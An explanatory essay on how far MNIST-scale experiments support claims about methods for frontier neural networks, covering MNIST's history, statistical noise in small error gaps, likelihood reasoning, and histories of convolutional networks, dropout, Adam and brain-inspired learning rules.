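# Whether MNIST-scale experiments can count as preliminary evidence for methods meant for large neural networks

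## What is an MNIST-scale experiment, and what is claimed for it?

MNIST is a dataset of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, each labelled from 0 to 9. Machine-learning researchers have used it since the mid-1990s to compare programs that learn to recognise images, and many still test a new method on it before trying anything larger. An MNIST-scale experiment uses MNIST, or a similarly easy dataset, and a network that trains in seconds or minutes on one machine.

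Many of the methods that researchers test this way are meant for frontier systems, which are among the largest and most capable AI models of their time. Developers currently build these systems on large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next. When researchers report a gain on MNIST and suggest that their method would help a frontier system, readers have to judge how well the MNIST result supports that suggestion. This is harder in AI safety, because some of the systems that researchers hope to make safe do not exist yet and may differ from anything they can test today in ways that nobody can list in advance.

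### Where the digits came from

In the late 1980s the US Census Bureau wanted machines to read handwritten census forms, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collected handwriting samples to evaluate the available software. Census Bureau employees wrote the digits meant for training, and 500 high-school students, whose writing was much messier, wrote those meant for testing. Programs trained on the employees' digits misread fewer than 1% of them but about 10% of the students'.

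A gap like that makes it hard to tell a bad method from a mismatch between two groups of writers. In *The MNIST Database*, the web page where they distributed their own version, LeCun, Cortes and Burges argue that sensible conclusions require a result that does not depend on which samples were used for training and which for testing. So they mixed the two collections, taking half of the 60,000 training images and half of the test set from each. They put 250 of the students in the training set and the other 250 in the test set, and made sure that nobody's handwriting appears in both. They scaled each black-and-white image to fit a 20-by-20-pixel box, which introduced shades of grey along the edges, and then centred it by its centre of mass in a 28-by-28 field.

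The exact recipe for MNIST later went missing. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed it closely enough to trace each digit back to its source. By their account, the dataset was ready by the summer of 1994, and its creators had also prepared 60,000 test images but released only 10,000, possibly because the computers of the time would have been slow with the full set.

The mixing also determines what an MNIST score can mean. Because the test digits come from the same blend of people as the training digits, a low error shows that a program handles new handwriting of a familiar kind. Whether the method behind the program would do equally well on photographs or text is a question of external validity, which is whether an effect found in one setting also holds in the setting of interest. MNIST's creators had good reason to remove differences between settings, but as a result the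 dataset cannot by itself measure how well a method handles them.

MNIST became the usual first test largely because it was easy to use. LeCun and colleagues recommend it to people who want to try learning methods on real data "while spending minimal efforts on preprocessing and formatting". The dataset consists of four compressed files totaling about 11.6 megabytes. Their page also listed error rates by method, so anyone with a new idea could compare it with dozens of published results. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), MNIST was meant for comparing methods from the beginning. The textbook describes the dataset as highly influential and says that researchers now widely consider it too easy for current work.

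### A network small enough to count

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers. A network for MNIST might have 784 inputs, 128 hidden units and 10 outputs. Each input is the brightness of one pixel in a 28 × 28 image. Each hidden unit multiplies every input by a separate weight, adds up the products and a further number called a bias, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it is not. Each output is a weighted sum of the 128 hidden values plus a bias, and is the score for one digit. A final formula turns the ten scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

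The weights and biases are the network's parameters. The hidden layer has 784 × 128 weights and 128 biases, or 100,480 parameters. The output layer has 128 × 10 weights and 10 biases, or 1,290 parameters. The total is 101,770.

The parameters start at random values, and training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the network is performing. For this kind of task, the loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct digit. A network that gives every digit a probability of 10% has a loss of about 2.30, while one that gives the correct digit 90% has a loss of about 0.11. For each small batch of images, the training program calculates which direction to move each parameter to lower the loss, then moves them all slightly. One pass through all 60,000 training images is an epoch. Before training starts, researchers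 choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the size of the steps (the learning rate), the number of epochs and the number of hidden units.

After training, the researcher runs the network on the 10,000 test images, which it was not trained on. The share it gets wrong is the test error. In the table that LeCun and colleagues kept, a network with one hidden layer of 300 units has a test error of 4.7% (1998), and one with 800 units and the logarithmic loss has 1.6% (2003).

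A new method changes some part of this procedure, such as the loss, the rule for updating the parameters, or the architecture, meaning the arrangement of units and connections. To show that the change helps, the researcher compares the new method with an existing one, called the baseline. The comparison is fair only if the researcher tuned the hyperparameters of both methods with equal care. If the baseline ran with a poor learning rate, an improvement over it may be due entirely to the learning rate.

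### The distance to a frontier system

By a common rule of thumb, training costs about six arithmetic operations per parameter per example: two to use the parameter and about four to work out its correction. Ten epochs on MNIST amount to 600,000 examples, so the small network needs

6 × 101,770 × 600,000 ≈ 3.7 × 10¹¹ operations.

In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, listed xAI's language model Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ times as many as the digit network. A laptop that performed 100 billion useful operations a second would train the digit network in under four seconds and Grok 4 in about 160 million years. Training Grok 4 took an estimated 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s and cost about $490 million, though Epoch AI warns that the estimates rest largely on xAI's public statements,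 which are often vague.

Developers do not always publish such figures, and there may be larger runs than the largest known one. An informal estimate on the forum LessWrong, in the discussion around *My picture of the present in AI*, is about 10²⁷ operations for Anthropic's Mythos, though a factor of two hardly matters at this scale. Parameter counts are only guesses. Nesov suggests 10 to 20 trillion for the largest models of September 2026 in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, which would be roughly 100 to 200 million times the digit network's 101,770.

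The digit classifier differs from a language model in data, objective and architecture as well as size, so enlarging it would not turn it into anything like a language model. An MNIST image is a fixed grid of brightness values that shows one of ten digits, whereas text is a sequence of discrete symbols, many of them rare, on every subject that people write about. The digit network is trained to pick which of ten labels a person gave the image. A language model in its main stage of training predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from a vocabulary of many thousands, and the correct answer comes from the text itself. The small network connects every pixel to every hidden unit, while most language models are transformers, networks of many layers that repeatedly relate each token to others in the same passage.

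Two further differences are less obvious and can matter more to a particular method. The first is repetition. The digit network sees every image ten times, and many MNIST experiments repeat the images more often, whereas developers of large language models typically show the model most of its text once or a few times. A method that works by discouraging memorisation therefore has more memorisation to prevent on MNIST than it may have in a large training run. The second is that training on MNIST stops once the network classifies digits well, while a frontier system goes through later stages. Its developers train it on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Many proposals in AI safety concern these later stages, which have no counterpart in a plain digit classifier.

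### The case for trying it on MNIST anyway

Alex Cloud, an AI safety researcher, knows these differences and still recommends MNIST. His post *Omniscaling to MNIST* appeared between autumn 2025 and early February 2026. Its premise is that future AI may look very different from today's AI, but that good ideas work well across all model sizes, domains and training regimes, which Cloud calls omniscaling. If so, a method that will scale up to powerful future systems should also scale down to MNIST.

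The premise leads to a simple routine for testing clever-sounding ideas in machine learning. The researcher first asks whether the idea could apply to MNIST at all, and if so, runs the experiment. If the idea could not apply or the experiment fails, the researcher drops it. If the experiment succeeds, the idea might be good, and the researcher goes on to more realistic experiments or to theory. Success on MNIST is thus necessary but not sufficient. Cloud advises against answering the first question quickly, since the translation between a language model and a digit classifier can be subtle. He also accepts other simple datasets, such as TinyStories for work with small language models.

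He gives two reasons for the habit. The first is that research is a search through many plausible ideas, and small experiments make that search faster. The second is that a researcher who works only with current language models may be misled by a method that succeeds because of some incidental property of those models, which their successors may lack. MNIST is very unlike a language model, so an idea that works on both probably does not depend on something specific to either. This second argument requires success on both, so an MNIST result alone is not enough.

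Cloud calls the mindset flawed but helpful. He says the omniscaling assumption is false, partly because effective learners exploit structure in their data that digits lack. He recommends the mindset as a working habit for choosing projects, not as a law about neural networks.

Cloud is stricter about what researchers may tell others. He asks anyone who presents MNIST experiments "as even preliminary evidence of a method's efficacy" to also offer a concrete idea of how the method could apply to real-world AI systems and a plausible argument that it would work well on them. No MNIST run produces either, so on Cloud's terms an inference from MNIST results to frontier systems depends mostly on the argument. The experiment shows that the effect occurs in at least one trained network.

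### Three things a toy result may be offered as

When used this way, MNIST is a toy benchmark, a simplified task that researchers study for what it may show about harder tasks. People often disagree about toy benchmarks because they have different uses in mind.

**MNIST can be used to check that code works.** A commenter under Cloud's post considers MNIST too easy to be a good starting point, but useful mostly for confirming that an implementation of a diffusion model (a network that generates images) "isn't fatally broken or something". The check works because the expected result is known. If a digit classifier like the one above finishes training with a test error of 30%, something is wrong with the program. An error of 2% means the program probably runs as intended, but doesn't show whether the method is any good.

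One claim is that an MNIST result can justify spending more effort on a method. How strong the evidence must be depends on how much time and money the next step takes. Cloud trained 256 networks for ten epochs each in 15 seconds on a single graphics processor. A test that quick can be wrong quite often and still be worth running, provided it sorts ideas somewhat better than chance. His example is gradient routing, a method that controls which data may update which parts of a network. The first MNIST result came within hours of the idea. Together with conceptual arguments, it persuaded him and his teammates to commit to the project, which they extended to language models over the following months. Few would object to committing that much effort on such evidence. A frontier training run needs stronger evidence, since even experienced developers with far better evidence than MNIST results can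 be disappointed. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recalls the poor reception of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 2025 and quotes an Epoch AI analyst who believes OpenAI itself thought the model worse at coding than a smaller one from Anthropic.

**Evidence that the method scales.** A method scales if its benefit over a well-tuned alternative persists as model, data and compute grow. An MNIST result is a single measurement at the bottom of a range that spans fifteen orders of magnitude in compute, so it can't show a trend. The benefit might hold steady as networks grow, or it might vanish at a thousand times the size because larger networks solve the same problem without the method. Researchers can tell which is the case only if they have measurements at several sizes, or a reason to think the mechanism does not depend on size.

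The phrase "preliminary evidence" can cover either of the last two uses. A researcher may mean that the method deserves a try on a small language model, which a good MNIST result and a sensible idea can often justify. The researcher may also mean that the method will probably help a frontier system. A reader assessing that forecast should look for the argument that Cloud asks for before looking at the error rates.

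## How much does a good result on MNIST tell you?

Most MNIST results compare a new method's error rate with a baseline's. The difference is usually small, because almost every method does well on MNIST and the best ones misclassify only a few dozen of the 10,000 test digits.

### What is left to improve

The simplest method in common use is a linear classifier, which scores each digit with a weighted sum of the pixels and has no hidden units. A classifier of this kind has the highest error in the list that LeCun and colleagues kept, at 12%. *Scaling down Deep Learning* (Greydanus, 2020) reports a lower error, about 6%, for logistic regression, which is a linear classifier trained with the logarithmic loss.

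A nearest-neighbour classifier learns no weights at all. It keeps the training images and gives each new image the label of the stored images that it most resembles. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights across the image, so that it can detect the same stroke wherever the stroke appears. Published test errors for these methods and for ordinary networks include the following:

| Method | Test error | Digits misread out of 10,000 |
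|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 12% | 1,200 |
| Network with one hidden layer of 800 units | 1.6% | 160 |
| Nearest neighbours, allowing for shifts and rotations | 0.96% | 96 |
| The 800-unit network, trained with distorted copies of the digits | 0.7% | 70 |
| Nearest neighbours, allowing for bent strokes | 0.52% | 52 |
| Six-layer ordinary network, trained with distorted copies | 0.35% | 35 |
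| Best single convolutional network without distorted copies (as of 2018) | 0.25% | 25 |
| Three convolutional networks combined, trained with rotated and shifted copies | 0.09% | 9 |

A network with one hidden layer makes over 1,000 fewer errors on MNIST than a linear classifier, leaving 160 for later methods to remove. A good nearest-neighbour classifier removes two-thirds of those without learning any features. A low error on MNIST therefore doesn't require the kind of learning that makes neural networks useful for photographs or text.

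The 800-unit network appears twice in the table. Adding distorted copies of the training digits cut its errors from 160 to 70, with no change to the network. If a researcher used distorted copies with a new method but forgot to use them with the baseline, the copies could easily account for the whole improvement.

Some of the remaining errors come from the data rather than the classifier. At least four images in the dataset have the wrong label, so a network that reads one of them correctly is marked wrong. Four images make little difference to a total of 160 errors but a considerable one to a total of 25. Other digits are hard to read. People misread about 1.5% of the high-school students' digits, which make up half of the test set. At that rate a person would get about 75 of those 5,000 digits wrong, so the best networks already match the recorded labels better than people do. Much of the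 difference between these networks' scores probably comes from digits that human readers would disagree about.

### A gap of five images

Suppose a baseline has a test error of 0.30% and a new method has 0.25%. A paper could describe this as a one-sixth reduction in errors, but it amounts to 25 misread digits instead of 30.

The 10,000 test digits are a sample of all the digits that people might write, and another sample would give a slightly different error. The standard error measures how large such differences typically are. For an error rate *p* on *n* independent images it is

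√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.003 × 0.997/10,000) ≈ 0.00055,

or 0.055 percentage points. A network whose true error is 0.30% would score between about 0.19% and 0.41% on 95% of such test sets. The gap of 0.05 points is smaller than one standard error.

This comparison is too pessimistic in one respect, since both networks read the same digits. A paired test therefore uses only the digits that one network misreads and the other doesn't. Suppose both misread the same 20 digits, the baseline misreads another 10, and the new method misreads another 5. The shared 20 don't show which network is better. If the networks were equally good, each of the other 15 errors would be equally likely to come from either one, like a coin toss. Fifteen tosses split at least as unevenly as 10 to 5 about 30% of the time.

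A gap of five images is most favourable to the new method if it corrects five of the baseline's errors and makes no new ones. Five fair coin tosses all land the same way 6.25% of the time. Researchers usually require less than 5%, so a gap of five images on MNIST can never meet that standard in this test. Correcting six errors and making no new ones would just meet it.

When Yadav and Bottou restored the 50,000 test digits that MNIST's creators had left out, classifiers' error rates on the larger set were slightly different, but their ranking remained broadly reliable. Yadav and Bottou credit this to pairing, which means comparing classifiers on the same digits.

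Researchers normally want to compare two methods, but a paired test still compares two particular networks. Because training starts from random parameters, two runs of the same program produce different networks that misread different digits. The remedy is to train many networks with each method, using different random starting points, or seeds, and compare the averages. Researchers have little excuse for skipping this step on MNIST, since Cloud could train 256 networks in 15 seconds.

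More seeds reduce the uncertainty that comes from training, but every network is still tested on the same 10,000 digits, with the same wrong labels. These digits also come from a limited number of writers, and digits by one person share that person's habits. The 10,000 images therefore carry less information than 10,000 independent ones would, and the true sampling error is probably larger than the formula gives.

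Repeating an experiment with more random seeds can't correct for a badly tuned baseline, because the new method has the same unfair advantage in every run. Repetition also can't show whether a real advantage depends on something peculiar to small images of digits.

### If MNIST is too easy, what else is small?

The commenter under *Omniscaling to MNIST* who would keep the dataset mainly for checking code has a more basic objection than noise. Logistic regression more or less solves the task, the comment runs, and as a result "mnist models are often not doing any interesting cognition". A researcher who relies on such models will throw away good ideas that only start to work in more capable networks, and will keep ideas that work only on very easy datasets. (Whether MNIST rejects many good ideas is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

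Logistic regression classifies 94% of MNIST's test digits correctly, and a good network more than 99%. The difference looks small, but logistic regression misreads about 600 of the 10,000 digits and the best single convolutional network only 25, so the network must be computing something that a weighted sum of pixels can't. But that ability matters for only about one digit in 17, so an experiment that averages over all the digits mostly measures how the network handles easy ones.

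The commenter adds that MNIST saves less computing than people think. Graphics processors are less efficient with small matrices than with large ones, so most of an MNIST run is overhead, and a network can still train in seconds on a somewhat harder dataset. The alternatives suggested in the thread are Fashion-MNIST and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced collection of photographs.

Fashion-MNIST is the easiest replacement to adopt. Han Xiao created it in 2017 from the catalogue images of Zalando, an online clothing shop. Its images match MNIST's in number, size and file format, but show ten categories of clothing, shoes and bags, so a researcher can often switch to it by changing one line of a program. One of the best results by 2020 was 96.91% accuracy, or 309 misread images, compared with a few dozen for MNIST. The blog version of *Scaling down Deep Learning* calls it only "a bit more difficult"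 than MNIST and finds CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, better for distinguishing convolutional networks from ordinary ones and from each other.

Another option is to keep the digits but remove most of the training data. Michael Nielsen made a series of reduced versions of MNIST, the smallest of which has one training example of each digit. He still tests programs on 10,000 images. With so few examples, a method needs good assumptions about how digits vary, whereas with 60,000 it can rely on the training set containing similar images.

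Greydanus built a dataset, MNIST-1D, in which each example is a line of 40 numbers instead of a grid of 784. He drew ten templates of 12 points each, which look roughly like the digits 0 to 9 when plotted. A short program pads each template with extra points, moves it to a random position, rescales it, adds noise and a slope, smooths the result and reduces it to 40 points. The default set has 4,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples. Because a program generates the data, a researcher can vary the amount of noise or shifting to see which methods do worse, which is impossible with a fixed set of scanned digits.

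*Scaling Down Deep Learning with MNIST-1D* (Greydanus and Kobak, 2024) is a later version of this work, presented at a leading machine-learning conference. The accuracies below are from the original paper. The recurrent network reads the numbers in order, one at a time, and the shuffled version reorders the 40 positions the same way in every example.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Ordinary network | Convolutional network | Recurrent network | Human expert |
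|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| MNIST-1D | 32% | 68% | 94% | 91% | 96% |
| MNIST-1D, shuffled | 32% | 68% | 56% | 57% | about 30% |

The ordinary and convolutional networks have nearly the same accuracy on MNIST, but on MNIST-1D they differ by 26 percentage points, or 260 test examples. That is about 16 times the standard error of the difference, even though the test set is a tenth the size of MNIST's. A benchmark much smaller than MNIST can therefore distinguish methods much more clearly, provided that the task allows their accuracies to differ substantially.

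The shuffled row helps explain the gap. Shuffling changes only the order of the points. The ordinary network, which makes no use of order, scores the same, while the convolutional network falls from 94% to 56%. The convolutional network's advantage must therefore come from its built-in assumption that neighbouring points are related. Much of that advantage does not show up on MNIST, probably in part because its digits are already centred.

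MNIST-1D also leaves convolutional networks little room to improve. The convolutional network was close to the human expert's accuracy from the start, and *Exploring the Performance of ML/DL Architectures on the MNIST-1D Dataset* (Beebe, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reports that some newer convolutional designs come near human accuracy. Researchers who want to compare those designs will soon need to add more noise or use another dataset.

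A dataset that separates methods clearly may still favour the wrong ones. Greydanus used MNIST-1D to search for a better activation function, the rule that turns a hidden unit's weighted sum into its output. The search found an unusual function that beat the standard choices on MNIST-1D by more than five percentage points of accuracy, according to Beebe and colleagues. Greydanus then tried it in convolutional networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where its final test loss was middling. It lowered the training loss quickly at the start, which is close to what the search had optimised. He suspects that a search on larger models would find a better function. The change from an ordinary network to a convolutional one may also partly explain the result. The five-point lead was far outside the noise, yet it did not carry over to two other small datasets.

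### From a pass to a probability

In this section, a method passes if it beats its baseline on MNIST. Even if methods that scale usually pass, we need to know how often other methods pass to judge how strongly a pass suggests that a method scales. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a pass if the method scales, divided by the probability of a pass if it does not.

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of new methods scale to large networks, and that a method passes a test on MNIST 90% of the time if it scales and 60% of the time if it doesn't. Out of 1,000 methods, 50 scale, and 45 of those pass. Of the 950 that don't scale, 570 pass. Of the 615 methods that pass, 45 scale, so a method that passes has a 7.3% chance of scaling, up from 5%.

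Multiplying odds gives the same result. The method starts at odds of 1 to 19, and the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so the odds become 1.5 to 19, a probability of 7.3%.

A researcher learns more from a failure. Of the 385 methods that fail, only five scale, so a method that has failed has a 1.3% chance of scaling. On these numbers, MNIST works tolerably well as the kind of filter Cloud recommends. A researcher who dropped every failure would discard 380 bad ideas and lose five good ones, and each test would take minutes. But passing the test is weak support for a claim about frontier systems, because more than nine out of ten methods that pass will not scale.

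The 60% is reasonable because, if a pass means any improvement over the baseline, a method that makes no difference will pass nearly half the time by luck. Weak baselines and methods that help only with digits push the figure higher. The 90% could be too high. If the commenter is right that many good ideas need a more capable network before they work, methods that scale might also pass only 60% of the time, and a pass would not be evidence that a method scales.

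Now suppose the test is harder, so that 90% of the methods that scale still pass but only 10% of the others do, which gives a likelihood ratio of 9. Then 45 methods that scale and 95 that don't scale would pass, so a pass raises the chance that a method scales from 5% to 32%. That chance would justify a serious follow-up, although the method would still probably fail to scale.

Repeating the experiment with different seeds and requiring a larger margin filter out useless methods that would otherwise pass by luck. Tuning the baseline carefully filters out some more. None of these steps catches a method that helps on MNIST for reasons that don't carry over, as several well-known methods did (discussed in the next section). Catching those requires a second task that differs from MNIST in the respect that matters, and training a small language model is often a better choice than using another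 image dataset.

Even a demanding test loses its value if the researcher takes it many times and reports one result. Imagine twenty variants of one idea, with different settings or small changes to the formula, which either all scale or all fail to scale. Suppose also that each variant of an idea that does not scale has its own independent 10% chance of passing. The chance that at least one of the twenty passes is then

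1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

If the idea does scale, at least one variant is almost certain to pass, compared with an 88% chance if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio for "the best variant passed" is therefore about 1/0.88, or 1.14, which raises the chance that the idea scales from 5% to only 5.7%. A reader who is shown only the best variant will assume a likelihood ratio of 9 and put that chance at 32%. The same thing can happen across a field when many groups try ideas on one dataset and publish only the successes.

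Reporting only the best score hides how many variants failed. About 18 of the twenty variants would pass if the idea scales and about two if it doesn't, so reporting all twenty results would leave little doubt about whether it scales. Real variants share code, data and a baseline, so their results aren't fully independent. The full count would therefore be less decisive than in this example, but still much more useful than the best score.

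In all three cases, an idea that scales has at least a 90% chance of producing the reported pass, yet the probability a reader should give to the idea scaling ranges from about 6% to 32%. The range comes entirely from differences in how often methods that don't scale also pass. An MNIST error rate doesn't show how often that happens, and the best available guide is how earlier methods did when researchers tried them beyond MNIST.

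## What became of methods first shown on MNIST?

Cloud thinks the best reason to test ideas on MNIST is the record of past research. In *Omniscaling to MNIST*, he credits MNIST experiments with helping to establish convolutional networks, dropout, the Adam optimizer, variational autoencoders and generative adversarial networks, among other results. Greydanus lists the same five methods and writes that they "began life as MNIST experiments" before scientists scaled them up. He compares MNIST to the fruit fly, which geneticists studied long before anyone sequenced the human genome.

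All five methods succeeded, but other methods did just as well on MNIST and then made no progress beyond it. People leave those methods out when they list reasons to use the dataset.

### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network reuses the same small grids of weights across the whole image, so it has far fewer weights to learn than an ordinary network.

Yann LeCun's group published its first convolutional networks in 1989, five years before MNIST existed, so Greydanus's phrase is slightly wrong about this case. One of the group's early comparisons used only 480 images. One person drew 12 examples of each digit with a mouse, and the researchers placed each drawing in four horizontal positions. They randomly split the images into 320 for training and 160 for testing, so many test images were shifted copies of training drawings, which suited a network built to tolerate shifts. A network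 with no hidden layer got 80.0% right with 2,570 parameters, while a convolutional network got 98.4% right with 1,060. Also in 1989, the group trained a larger network on 7,291 digits from real US zip codes, which took three days on a workstation.

Reading digits was the practical goal for LeCun's group, not a stand-in for a harder task. From 1996, the company NCR sold banks cheque-reading machines that used one of the group's networks, and by 2001 these machines were reading an estimated 20 million cheques a day, about a tenth of all cheques in the US.

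Evidence that convolutional networks would also work on large collections of photographs came only in 2012, when Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained one on 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Their network had about 60 million parameters, a thousand times as many as LeCun's 1998 network. ImageNet's yearly competition asked programs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Their entry left the right category out of its five best guesses for 15.3% of photographs, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Between 1998 and 2012, digit scores gave little reason to prefer convolutional networks, because support vector machines, a rival method, did about as well on digits. Researchers needed faster processors and far more labelled photographs to show the difference.

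Convolutional networks remain common in systems that handle images and sound, though most language models are transformers instead.

### Dropout

A large network trained on few examples can memorise them, and its hidden units come to depend on the specific behaviour of other units. Dropout discourages this by switching off a random half of the hidden units each time a training example is presented. Because any other hidden unit may be off, each one has to learn something useful in many combinations. For testing, the researcher switches all the units on and halves their outgoing weights, since twice as many are active as during training.

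Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, tested dropout on MNIST first. The best published result for an ordinary network, trained without distorted copies of the images or other aids, was 160 errors. Dropout in the hidden layers reduced this to about 130, and also dropping a random 20% of the input pixels reduced it to about 110. A fall of 50 errors is well beyond chance variation on 10,000 test digits, and dropout beat the earlier result in several networks of different sizes.

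The same paper contains four harder tests:

| Task | Error without dropout | Error with dropout | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.60% | 1.10% | 31% |
| Speech sounds (TIMIT) | 22.7% | 19.7% | 13% |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16.6% | 15.6% | 6% |
| Photographs in 1,000 categories (ImageNet) | 48.6% | 42.4% | 13% |
| News articles (Reuters) | 31.05% | 29.62% | 5% |

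Dropout helped on every task, but by less than one would have expected from MNIST. The comparison also somewhat favors dropout, because Hinton and colleagues chose the architectures for speech and photographs that worked best with dropout, and others might have worked better without it. On ImageNet, dropout also beat the best earlier result from outside the study, a 45.7% error rate.

The paper that reported dropout's MNIST result also tested it at large scale, by the standards of 2012. The network that won the ImageNet competition that year used dropout, and so did the first transformers in 2017. Developers of large language models have mostly stopped using it in the main stage of training. Hinton and colleagues trained their digit networks for 3,000 epochs, whereas a language model sees most of its text only once or a few times, so there is much less memorisation for dropout to prevent.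 In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Liu, Bauer and Manning found that models of up to 1.4 billion parameters did better without dropout.

Dropout kept working as networks grew for several years, then stopped helping in frontier models when developers changed how they trained them. No one could have predicted this from an MNIST experiment in 2012, or from the ImageNet experiment.

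### Adam

An optimizer is the rule that uses gradients to update a network's parameters. A parameter's gradient measures how steeply the loss would rise if the parameter increased. The simplest rule, stochastic gradient descent, subtracts a fixed multiple of the gradient from each parameter, so parameters with large gradients change much more than those with small ones. Momentum, a common refinement, averages recent gradients to smooth the updates.

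Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient *g* and one of its square. With the usual settings, each training step updates them as follows:

*m* ← 0.9*m* + 0.1*g*

*v* ← 0.999*v* + 0.001*g*²

Both averages start at zero and are too small at first, so Adam divides *m* by 1 − 0.9ᵗ and *v* by 1 − 0.999ᵗ at step *t*. It then moves the parameter by

−0.001 × *m̂*/(√*v̂* + 10⁻⁸),

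where *m̂* and *v̂* are the corrected averages. Suppose the first gradient is 5. Then *m* = 0.5 and *v* = 0.025, the corrected values are 5 and 25, and the step has size 0.001 × 5/5 = 0.001. If the gradient had been 0.05, the step would still be 0.001. When gradients keep changing sign, *m* shrinks while *v* does not, and the steps get shorter. A researcher can therefore choose a sensible step size without knowing how large the gradients will be.

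Kingma and Ba (2014) compared Adam fairly with other optimizers by searching a dense grid of settings for each one. Their first experiment was logistic regression on MNIST. Adam converged about as fast as gradient descent with momentum, and both were faster than AdaGrad, an earlier method that also adapts the step for each parameter. On that experiment alone, Adam would have failed a test that required it to beat gradient descent with momentum. In a larger network trained on MNIST, with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, Adam converged faster than the alternatives.

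The paper's other experiments are better evidence for Adam. In a task that classified film reviews by the words they contain, where most inputs are zero, Adam matched AdaGrad, and both beat gradient descent with momentum by a large margin. In a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, AdaGrad was much slower than the other two, and Adam was marginally ahead of momentum. It took more than one dataset to show that Adam was at or near the front on every task, while each rival did badly on at least one.

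Kingma and Ba also offered a proof that Adam converges on a class of simple problems. In 2018, Reddi, Kale and Kumar found an error in the proof and gave a simple problem on which Adam does not converge to the best answer. The finding had little practical effect because Adam was already a standard way to train large networks. Researchers trained the first transformers with it in 2017, and OpenAI used it to train the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 in 2020. A variant called AdamW is still a common choice for large language models, though some developers now use a newer optimizer, Muon, for many of the weights.

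The other two methods on the lists generate images. In 2013, Kingma and Welling demonstrated variational autoencoders on MNIST and a set of face images. These networks learn to compress an image into a few numbers and rebuild it, and many image generators still use a descendant of them for compression. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues tested generative adversarial networks on MNIST, face images and CIFAR-10. In this method, one network makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones. It led image generation for several years until diffusion models overtook it.

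### Learning rules modelled on the brain

Nearly all neural networks learn by backpropagation. The training program compares the network's output with the correct answer and sends the error backwards, one layer at a time, to calculate how each weight should change. It gets each layer's error signal by multiplying the signal from the layer above by the weights that connect the two, used in reverse. A brain could hardly do the same, because its return pathway would need an exact copy of the forward connections. So researchers have looked for rules that a brain might follow and that still train deep networks.

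Feedback alignment replaces the weights that backpropagation uses to send the error backward with random weights, which are drawn before training and never changed. It computes the output error as usual, multiplies it by these random weights on the way back, and updates each layer as though the resulting signal were correct. The random weights scramble the error at first, but the method can work because the forward weights adjust during training until they roughly agree with the random ones. The signal then pushes each layer in a useful direction. Direct feedback alignment, a variant, sends the output error straight to every layer.

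Target propagation sends back desired activities instead of errors. Each layer gets a second set of weights, which the program trains to run the layer in reverse, so that they guess the activity below from the activity above. The program starts with the correct label at the top, uses the reverse weights to work out what each lower layer should have produced, and trains each layer to come closer to its target. The reversal is never exact, so difference target propagation corrects for it:

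target = activity + reverse(target above) − reverse(activity above).

An error in the reversal affects the last two terms in much the same way, so it largely cancels. If the layer above already has the activity it should have, the two terms cancel completely and the layer doesn't change.

Both families of rules did well on MNIST, but hardly anyone had tried target propagation on anything harder. In 2018, Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues tested both families on three datasets in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*. They chose network designs that suited difference target propagation and tuned each learning rule's settings separately, so that backpropagation had no unfair advantage. The networks in the table process small patches of the image, as convolutional networks do, but don't share weights between positions, because biological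 neurons can't. The simplified version of difference target propagation removes the remaining backpropagation that the original used near the output.

| Learning rule | MNIST error | CIFAR-10 error | ImageNet error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1.17% | 32.41% | 71.43% |
| Feedback alignment | 1.26% | 37.44% | 93.08% |
| Difference target propagation | 1.52% | 39.47% | 98.34% |
| Simplified difference target propagation | 1.98% | 46.63% | 99.28% |

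On MNIST, feedback alignment misclassified nine more digits than backpropagation, a difference well within the noise. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was five percentage points lower. On ImageNet, it classified about 7% of images correctly, compared with about 29% for backpropagation and 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 categories. The four learning rules rank in the same order on every dataset, so the MNIST ranking was correct, but the MNIST results did not show that the differences would become disabling on harder datasets.

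The problem could also go unnoticed on CIFAR-10, because the brain-like rules came close to backpropagation mainly when the network was too crude for either to do well. In fully connected networks, feedback alignment had 41.97% error and backpropagation 41.32%. When Bartunov and colleagues switched to the patch-based design, backpropagation improved by almost nine percentage points and feedback alignment by less than five.

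Bartunov and colleagues point out that digits have a standard appearance. Pictures of a 7 resemble each other more than pictures of a bird do, so a program can recognize many digits by matching templates, and a deep network matters less. A poor error signal does most harm in the lower layers, which are furthest from the output. The harm probably didn't show on MNIST because a network can read digits even with mediocre lower layers.

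"Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures" gives three possible interpretations of the learning rules' failure on ImageNet. The existing rules might work on large networks after modification or better tuning. Researchers might need new rules. Or people might do well on such tasks partly because they have abilities that a plain network lacks, such as those built in by evolution, in which case the failure would count less against the rules as theories of the brain. The paper also warns against concluding that target propagation can never work on ImageNet, because engineers had spent years adapting network designs to backpropagation and nobody had done the same for its rivals.

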